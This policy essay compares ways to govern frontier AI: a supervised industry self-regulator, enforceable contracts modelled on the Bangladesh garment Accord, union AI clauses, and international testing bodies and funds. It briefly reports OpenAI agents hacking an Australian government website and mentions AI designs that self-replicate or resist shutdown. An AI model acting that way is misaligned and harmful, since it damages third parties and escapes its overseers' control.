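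Under Thomas's proposal, each new independent governor would need approval from a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. He wants people whom the companies respect, with the temperament of activist investors more than of eminent academics. But this gives the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain it, and the industry would be most likely to block candidates with a record of restraining companies. The supervisor could also veto candidates, which would keep out obvious industry allies but would not help a tough candidate whom the companies had blocked.

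In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) asks for stronger protections: a public-interest majority, legally required funding, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. The limits on movement address drift most directly, but they would also make recruitment harder, because most people who can test frontier models work for companies that build them.

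Some critics would not accept even a well-designed board. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Congress to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set binding safety standards. Supporters of a supervised body can reply that no rule would take effect until an agency approved it, which narrows the disagreement to who writes the first draft. That still matters, because an agency with few experts of its own will find it difficult to spot what a draft leaves out. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, takes a middle position, arguing that a self-regulatory body can be only one part of AI regulation.

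### How much power a private body may hold

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, US courts let private organisations help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. Frazier (2026) explains in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that a private AI regulator may therefore be unconstitutional if the government supervises it loosely, but that the approvals and appeals required by close supervision bring back the delays it was supposed to avoid.

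The history of securities regulation suggests that supervision tends to tighten. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. As SEC chairman, William O. Douglas compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door that it hoped never to use. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power to review many more rules and disciplinary decisions. More recently, FINRA tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the case.

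An AI body would face the same problem whenever it blocked a model. A developer that has to wait for an appeal may lose its lead over competitors even if it wins, but if it can release the model in the meantime, the model may cause harm before the ruling. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

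Thomas has a reasonable answer to the nondelegation problem. Under his proposal, the government supervisor would approve every rule, could edit rules within limits, and could enforce them itself. He would reserve formal hearings for the rare disputes that the body and a company could not settle.

Frazier would rather split the work among several small private bodies. Each would test models under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for cyberattacks or the health department for biological risks. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the tests. A government agency could impose penalties or block a release, but a private body could do so only after an independent agency review. This arrangement would probably be easier to defend in court. But the most capable models are general-purpose, so a developer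 might have to satisfy several bodies at once. Frazier also acknowledges that companies could try to steer their models towards the most lenient body.

Morgan's objection is more radical. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued in *Kielczewski v. SEC* that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. That clause requires people who exercise real executive power to be appointed through a process that involves Congress, and Morgan thinks the president must also be able to remove them. FINRA's officials write rules and enforce federal law without any such appointment. If a court accepted this argument, the ruling would endanger both FINRA and any AI version of it.

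Thomas's safeguards do not answer Morgan's objection. Thomas likes a private board because the president cannot fire its governors, but Morgan thinks this makes the board illegal. Congress could let the president appoint and remove the governors, but the board would then lose the independence that was a main reason for having it.

### Who decides which companies belong

The membership threshold determines who pays, who has to take the tests and who votes on the rules. Existing members could use it against competitors by setting it low, which would burden small companies with costs that large ones can easily absorb. They could also set it high, which would spare small companies those costs but deny them a vote on rules they would have to follow once they grew.

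Several members of the administration suspect that the large companies want this kind of advantage. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

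Thomas shares some of this worry, so he would let the supervisor set the line and the private body only advise. He also wants start-ups that train frontier models to be members so they have a vote, and argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training. Hassabis's plan is more open to the worry because the body itself would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model. His plan exempts all models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which should reassure most small developers but would do less for a company just below the line.

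### Where the plan stands in December 2026

No supervised body exists, and the White House has chosen a different approach. In July, Kahn found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and that even Sacks saw merit in it. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but it stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

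Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each told Trump they preferred the existing light-touch approach. They worried about who would sit on the proposed body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had business reasons, since two of them run companies the body would regulate and the third sells chips to such companies. Wiles and Bessent had pushed for more oversight, but Trump did not agree to set up the body. On 14 September he said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", and two weeks later he signed the White House Accord.

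The administration has not publicly returned to the idea since. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the results as a joint statement on cryptography and deadlines for each company's own controls and audits.

Trump could still create a weaker version without Congress. Thomas suggests that he use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, to protect the developers from antitrust claims while they set up a preliminary body. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met its standards. This approach would remove the antitrust risk from the accord's regular meetings, but it would work only if the president wanted the body.

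The full version needs a statute, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. A version under the SEC may face particular difficulty in the Senate, because Warren, a longstanding critic of FINRA, is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC. Warren said in December that Huang's conduct in a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy showed why Congress had to pass laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A bipartisan House bill, the Frontier Act, would keep private testers but have a Commerce Department official license them,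 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back the planned Standards Authority. These are the three companies that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk feared would dominate a supervised body. The authority will not be able to make Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX obey its rules, and no agency will be able to overrule it.

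## The case for binding contracts that affected groups can enforce

Supporters of enforceable contracts think a company's promise protects the people at risk only as far as those people can enforce it. They want organisations of affected groups to sign the agreement, share control of the body that carries it out, and have the right to take a company to arbitration. Neither the White House Accord nor a supervised self-regulatory organisation gives the people at risk a way to act for themselves.

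Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, call this approach "industrial democracy", meaning that people affected by rules should help to govern. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, calling for well-resourced worker and community organisations wherever key decisions are made. The best worked example, though, is an agreement on fire and building safety in Bangladeshi clothing factories.

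### The Rana Plaza collapse and the Accord

On 23 April 2013 a municipal engineer examined cracks in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building on the outskirts of Dhaka, and recommended evacuation. The shops and a bank branch closed that afternoon, but workers in the building's five garment factories had to return the next day or lose their jobs. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman, 2019) reports that Human Rights Watch later argued the disaster might never have happened if the workers had had more of a voice.

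Labour groups already had a written remedy, a March 2012 memorandum on factory safety. The retailer Gap had helped write it. But according to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers, Gap announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead.

The collapse changed other companies' minds. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records that 40 brands and retailers soon signed a five-year Accord with eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed.

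The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave control to a steering committee. Unions and companies each had up to three seats, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee decided by majority vote if it could not reach consensus, so the chair could break a tie. Factory owners had places on an advisory board but no vote on the committee.

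Each company paid for the inspections and training in proportion to the volume of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. If the programme cost $8 million in one year, for example, a company with 2% of the signatories' volume would owe $160,000, and one with 10% would owe the $500,000 maximum instead of $800,000. This worked like a levy on signatories, but a company that never signed could still benefit without paying.

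The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory while in the post. The committee could not interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory's managers and workers' representatives, and no more than six weeks to publish it with any repair plan.

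Brands then had to make each factory carry out the repairs by a deadline. If a factory refused after several warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it. In return, they promised to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. They also had to require factories to keep paying workers for up to six months during a closure, and to let workers refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe.

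### How the unions enforced it

A union that thought a brand had broken the agreement first complained to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

*Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II*, a 2013 post by an arbitration lawyer on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, praised the brands for signing but suggested that the arbitration clause needed a quick review by a specialist. The criticism was fair, because when the unions first used the clause, the two sides still had to agree on the procedural rules, the legal seat and the institution that would administer the case. The 2018 version of the Accord named The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator.

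IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two fashion brands in July and October 2016, accusing them of failing to make factories repair hazards on time and failing to ensure that the factories could afford the work. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal formed in February 2017, ruled in September that it could hear the claims, and planned a hearing for March 2018. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

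IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) put the payments for factory repairs at more than $2.3 million. IndustriALL reported that one brand agreed in a settlement to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions.

The unions thus got money from companies that had not wanted to pay. But the tribunal never ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement, and it kept their names secret, so other brands learned little about what the contract required. The unions also relied on a law firm that worked for free. Affected groups with a right to arbitrate would need money to use it, which the common fund could provide.

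### The company-led alternative

Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in 2013. It also inspected factories, published reports and dropped suppliers that made too little progress. It differed mainly in who could hold the companies to their promises.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Just under 30, mostly North American |
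| Role of unions | Half of the votes, apart from the chair's | Limited |
| Minimum commitment | Five years | Two years |
| Enforcement against companies | Binding arbitration | No comparable right for unions |
| Factories inspected by April 2018 | 2,022 | 836, about half of them also in the Accord |
| Share of hazards repaired, as reported | 89% | 93% |
| After 2018 | Successor agreements | Programme closed |

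Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* gives the Alliance's repair rate, and Clean Clothes Campaign, which counted more than 100,000 hazards, gives the Accord's. By these figures, the repair rate was slightly higher without a binding contract.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. About half of the Alliance's factories also had to satisfy the Accord, so the Accord probably accounts for some of the Alliance's success. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety announces end of its tenure* (2019) reports that the Alliance had dropped 178 factories for slow progress by the time it closed. Dropping them may have raised the average progress among those that stayed. In International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories*, an official of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, asked who other than the companies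 was verifying the Alliance's reports.

### What independent researchers found

The Accord's own effect is hard to isolate because the Accord, the Alliance, a stricter labour law and a higher minimum wage all arrived in 2013. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) estimates the combined effect of all four from six rounds of Bangladesh's labour survey. It compares garment workers with other workers, in districts with many export factories and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large change, and wages rose by about 10%.

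The result for wages depends heavily on the comparison group. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), an earlier version of the same study, used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other industries whose past trends matched the garment industry's. In that version, women's wages three years after the collapse were about 20% lower than they would have been without it.

The most critical study, *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, also uses a synthetic control. It estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017. These figures are shortfalls against estimated growth, and Bossavie and colleagues found no noticeable drop in actual garment employment in the earlier version of their paper. The estimate also covers everything that followed the disaster, so it cannot isolate the Accord's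 effect. But if even a fraction of it is right, making factories safer kept some people from getting factory jobs, and those people had no representative on the committee.

Only one of the studies was a randomised experiment, and it tested the Alliance. Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, worked with the Alliance's brands and 84 factories that employed nearly 92,000 people. In a randomly chosen half of the factories, the Alliance spent six months enforcing a law that required safety committees of workers and managers.

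Compliance improved by 0.20 standard deviations and measured safety by 0.15, while the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15–16%. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs. But badly managed factories did not improve, and by the last visit the safety gain was no longer statistically significant. The Alliance paid for part of the research but had no right to review or block it. The experiment suggests that pressure from buyers can make factories somewhat safer even when no union can take the buyers to arbitration.

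Kabeer and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 2017 and found that about 80% of those in small factories and 40% in large ones had not heard of the Accord or the Alliance. Workers in affiliated factories were more likely to report safety training and a safety committee, even after the researchers allowed for factory size. Although the Accord gave union federations real power, only 4% of all workers surveyed said their factory had a union, and only 6% had received training on rights and bargaining.

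The programmes also missed many factories. New York University's Stern School of Business (2017) calculated that they covered only about 63% of workers in export garment factories. The rest worked mainly for small subcontractors, where conditions tend to be worse.

Factory owners bore most of the cost of repairs. The London School of Economics published interviews in which no manager reported getting loans or other help. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 participating firms with 143 others and found that participants had higher labour productivity but no gain in profits or market access. *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* (Ahsan and Iqbal, 2025) found, in preliminary results, that compliance slowed improvements in product quality but encouraged firms to adopt cost-saving technology.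 The repair costs and limited gains help explain why many owners wanted more say.

### The successor agreements

The Accord's committee agreed to hand its work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, after factory owners and the Bangladeshi government threatened the programme's survival. Since 2020, factory owners, brands and unions have each held a third of the power on the council.

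Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo written with two other labour rights groups, argues that the council has become too lenient. The council cut off 24 factories in 2021 but only five in the first ten months of 2024. Safer factories could partly explain that drop, but the export records are stronger evidence of leniency. Of the 57 factories the council had cut off, at least 44 were still shipping clothes more than 60 days later, and at least 13 were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord. The groups have long defended the old structure, but they took the export figures from customs data.

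The agreement has continued to attract brands. More than 190 signed a new version in 2018, and in 2021 the unions and brands turned it into an International Accord, which expanded to Pakistan in 2023. The current version runs for three years from November 2023 and renews automatically for three more. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that it had reached a record 300 signatories and said they bought from factories with 3.4 million workers. But nobody can force a brand to renew. When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal, four brands, including Hugo Boss, indicated they would not sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

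### What would carry over to AI

An AI accord could copy the steering committee almost unchanged, with developers and affected groups holding equal numbers of seats under a neutral chair. The hard part would be deciding who represents the affected groups, since most of them have no union. The payment formula would also transfer if fees were based on developers' revenue or the computing power they use for training, instead of on garment purchases.

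Independent inspection would improve on current practice. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can redact the reports. Under a contract like the Accord, a joint committee would choose the evaluator, who would publish by a fixed deadline. Some redactions would still be needed, because a full account of how a model helps to make a virus would be dangerous, but the committee, rather than the company, could decide what to redact.

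Arbitration as practiced in Bangladesh would be too slow for AI. The two cases took about 15 and 17 months to reach a settlement, and by then an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in dispute. An AI contract would need an arbitrator who could issue temporary orders within days.

The arbitrator would also need clear obligations to enforce. The garment inspectors could check a factory against Bangladesh's building code, but no equivalent code exists for frontier models. The first contracts would therefore work best for duties that are simple to check, such as paying into the fund, admitting the evaluator, publishing the report and disclosing an incident on time.

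The hardest thing to copy is the relationship between the brands and the factories. The brands signed the contract, but the inspectors went into factories the brands didn't own. If a factory refused to repair a staircase, it lost its customers, while the brand could buy its shirts elsewhere. A frontier developer would have to open its own models to inspection and bear the consequences of every failure. It also has no powerful buyer that could threaten to leave.

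### Who could take the brands' place

Banks, hospitals, software companies and other large customers come closest to the buyers in the Accord. They could sign an accord with unions and consumer groups, promising to buy only from developers that admit the common evaluator. They would have to act together, because a developer can do without one bank's business. Researchers at the University of Sussex (2025) similarly concluded from the Accord that manufacturers respond best when several buyers make the same demands and share the costs.

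Even a large group of customers would have less choice than the brands had, because the brands could pick from thousands of garment factories and only a handful of companies build frontier models. If three of those companies refused inspection, many customers would probably find an excuse to keep buying from them, as some Accord brands did with factories they had promised to drop.

Cloud providers could refuse to host a model that had not passed inspection. Thomas wants them to do this to uncertified foreign models. The approach is less promising against American developers, because Google both sells cloud computing and builds frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with its own data centres could also ignore such a refusal.

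Insurers could charge a developer more, or refuse cover, if it failed an inspection. This would matter only if developers expected legal claims too large to pay from their own funds. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Governments are large enough to act alone, but a dispute from early 2026 shows the risk of relying on them. According to HumanXAI's *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026), the Pentagon wanted unlimited use of Anthropic's technology, but Anthropic insisted on banning its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, though it said the deal would limit the same two uses.

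A public buyer can put great pressure on a frontier developer, but in this case it did so to remove safeguards. An accord that relied on federal purchasing would be only as strict as whichever administration was in office wanted. A group of private customers would be harder to assemble but less likely to change its demands after an election.

### Union contracts that already cover AI

Some workers can already enforce promises about AI against their employers, though not against developers. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes agreements won by the Financial Services Union in Ireland, the communication workers' union SLC-CGIL in Italy, and SEIU Local 668, which bargained with Pennsylvania's state government.

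Because employers were also unsure about AI, the Irish union presented early protections as good for both sides. The Italian case suggests that a union that cannot stop an AI tool can still help govern it. In Pennsylvania, the union sought broad agreements that would protect more kinds of workers, and state officials said that treating workers as experts improved the policies. All three unions had help from other unions or academics. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, concluded that unions will probably need more such help to protect members from job loss.

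Journalists at Politico have tested their contract's AI clause in arbitration. The contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces an AI tool that would materially affect their jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also have human oversight and meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico published AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention without human editing and gave subscribers a tool that wrote error-filled policy reports. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that, after months of further talks, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

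This is a striking result for a union of fewer than 300 journalists. It also supports starting with duties that are simple to check, because the arbitrator only had to decide whether Politico had given notice, bargained and supervised the tools, not whether AI was safe for journalism in general. But the ruling took 15 months, about as long as the garment disputes took to settle.

Hollywood writers won AI clauses in their 2023 Writers Guild of America contract by striking for almost five months. Under the contract, studios could not require a writer to use AI software and had to disclose when material they gave a writer came from AI.

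None of these contracts funds shared AI safety infrastructure or requires a company to test its models. They could still help create the missing buyers. An employer that owes its staff notice and human oversight has a reason to ask its AI supplier how often the product fails, and many employers with the same duty could ask together.

### A declaration without the companies

Civil society groups in the United States have also begun to agree on what they want from developers. In January 2026, about 90 political, community and thought leaders met privately in New Orleans. The organisers deliberately left out the major AI companies. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March. HumanXAI lists the declaration's five aims: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving individual liberty and holding AI companies legally accountable.

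The declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. It also calls for mandatory off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with people as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

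Leaving out the companies let the organisers write stronger demands than any developer would have accepted. But the declaration binds nobody and has no enforcement mechanism. The White House Accord includes six developers but no affected groups. A contract would need both sides, and the developers have little reason to negotiate over a ban on their main goal.

That could change quickly after a disaster, as it did in Bangladesh. In 2013 the unions could offer worried brands an agreement within three weeks, partly because they had already spent two years negotiating over a draft. The declaration's supporters have not yet written a contract that AI companies could sign in a similar situation.

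## The case for an international agreement and a common fund

When OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, the harm fell on Australians, but Australia had no say in the White House Accord that followed. Supporters of an international agreement think every national accord has this problem. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the frontier models, so most people at risk live in countries whose governments have no authority over those companies. Supporters want governments to agree on common safety rules and pay into a common fund for testing, research and incident reporting.

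Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argue that no single country can contain AI's risks or escape them. They cite the EU cybersecurity agency's count of 11,079 attacks in a year, 322 of them against more than one member state. This is fairly weak evidence, because those 322 are only about 3% of the total and the count covers cyberattacks of all kinds. The worst cases support the argument better, because a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would not stop at a border.

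Supporters also worry that companies will escape strict rules by moving. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, recall that Sam Altman threatened in 2023 to pull OpenAI's products out of Europe over the EU's planned AI Act. He backed down after a European commissioner challenged the threat, which suggests that companies find it hard to leave a large market. A developer could more easily move only its training and keep its customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a country that attracts such work with lax rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

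### A small group or a body open to all

Supporters disagree about who should join. Some would begin with a few capable states, which already have the money, chips and experts and could probably agree sooner. Others want a body open to every country, because people are unlikely to accept rules they had no part in writing and any country left outside could become a haven for developers avoiding those rules. Zeng and colleagues take this view and would put the United Nations at the centre.

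An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, since the United States has roughly 75% and China has 15%. But these two countries would also find it hardest to trust each other. A group of the United States and its allies would be easier to form, but it would leave out China, the second-largest developer of frontier AI.

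### What exists already

The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

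The members mainly work on making their tests comparable. In a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean experts gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. They met weekly to compare choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. Such choices alone can lead two institutes to get different scores from the same model.

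A later exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States. Members also tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

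In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and released its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance's subjects include choosing benchmarks, keeping proper logs and drawing out everything a model can do, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute added a paper arguing that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons.

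This work is useful, but the network cannot make anyone follow its advice. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched with a mission statement that contains no common budget, voting rule or right to test a model. Each institute therefore depends on its own government for money, and some governments give much more than others. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the US testing centre at $15 million and that of the British institute at almost $90 million, even though American companies release far more leading models.

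The UN has the opposite problem, with wide membership but little technical capacity. On 6 and 7 July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, academics and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Governments' first priority was to build countries' ability to use and develop AI, while most other groups put safety first. A common fund would face the same disagreement when deciding how to spend its money.

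The UN's scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 members from all regions. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is currently authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

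Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, has more money than any of these bodies. France, Google, Salesforce and philanthropies including the Ford and MacArthur foundations launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It began with commitments of $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. But much of its work is on open datasets and open-source tools rather than safety, and a foundation has no power to make a developer submit a model for testing. Current AI does show that a government, companies and philanthropies are willing to pay into the same international fund.

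### Three plans for something stronger

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on each other, starting with national regulation of frontier developers. The other three are an international agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project to build frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized countries build models together without the United States or China. Harris and Deb propose a small institution that philanthropists could set up without waiting for governments.

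| | Members | Money | Votes | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably US allies, without China | Access to chips is the main reward for joining | Left open | Set standards, monitor developers and later inspect data centres; members deny advanced chips to states that do not comply |
| Belfield's joint project | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, from governments and investors | The US government decides after consulting the others | Build frontier models and control who may use them |
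| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | "Bridge powers" with substantial AI resources but too few to compete alone | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure; members can also give computing power, data or staff | Left to the founders | Build frontier models and license them |
| Harris and Deb's interim institution | 50 to 60 experts, with no member states | Tens of millions of dollars from philanthropists for three years | Left open | Advise legislators and draft common standards |

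Belfield's agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Later it could monitor chips remotely and send inspectors to data centres. Members would refuse to export the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified, so a country hoping to become a compute haven could not get the chips it needed to attract developers.

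This is the only one of the three plans with a serious penalty for staying out. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the chips become obsolete too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long. But the penalty works only while frontier AI depends on huge numbers of these chips. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his case. China's Kimi K3 rivalled American systems despite US chip controls, which suggests the penalty is already weaker than it looked in 2024.

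Belfield expects the United States to insist on making the joint project's decisions itself, because it could be blocked or outvoted under any of the alternatives he considers. These are consensus, one vote per country, and votes partly based on contributions, as at the World Bank. Allies could only object or leave, so they would be helping to pay for models that an American president could keep from them. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave allies good reason to worry about this.

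Abecassis and colleagues, who include Bengio, want to avoid that dependence. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and its computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from about $3 billion. No bridge power could easily keep paying such sums alone. Members could contribute in proportion to their means, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Appointed managers would make most of the daily decisions.

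The partnership would start with far less computing power than the United States. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had AI computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They would also have to buy most of their new chips from American companies. The plan's supporters point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to go home.

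It is also unclear whether the partnership would make AI safer. Its supporters hope that a responsible project would draw researchers away from careless developers, which would then have to improve. But a well-funded new project could speed up the race among developers. Shared testing would be much cheaper and would not carry this risk.

Harris and Deb's institution would be the quickest to set up. Its experts would help any legislature that asked, design a model licensing system for countries to adopt, and try to keep national standards compatible. Within three years, the founders could hand it over to the UN. Harris and Deb's main precedent is Ted Turner's $1 billion gift to UN causes in 1997, which led to a foundation that other donors also used. They recognise that the donors' influence would need limits.

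With $30 million for three years and 55 experts, the institution could spend about $180,000 a year on each expert, including travel and offices. That is less than a fifth of what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs. Philanthropists could afford a good team of lawyers and policy experts at Harris and Deb's price, but probably not one that could test frontier models.

### How the ozone fund works

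None of these plans settles how a permanent fund would collect money or how the countries that pay into it would share control with those that receive money from it. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has done both since the early 1990s.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to make many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes when richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990, the protocol's members agreed in London to create a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

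Industrialised countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, which is based mainly on national income. Developing countries do not pay, so the paying countries' shares rise to cover the whole budget. If the paying countries' normal UN shares added up to 60%, for example, a country with a 6% share would pay a tenth of the budget.

A developing country qualifies for help if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. The fund pays only the extra cost of changing over. If a company could replace its old equipment for $2 million but needed $3 million for equipment that spared the ozone layer, the fund could cover the $1 million difference. Four international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out most of the projects.

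A committee of 14 countries approves the spending. Seven come from the paying countries and seven from the developing countries, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all 14 vote, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Neither group can therefore approve a project without the other's support.

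The members refill the fund every three years. A panel of experts estimates how much developing countries will need, and then governments negotiate the total. They agreed on up to $240 million for 1991–93 and $965 million for 2024–26. The three-year cycle lets donors review the results before they pay again and lets recipients know roughly how much money will be available.

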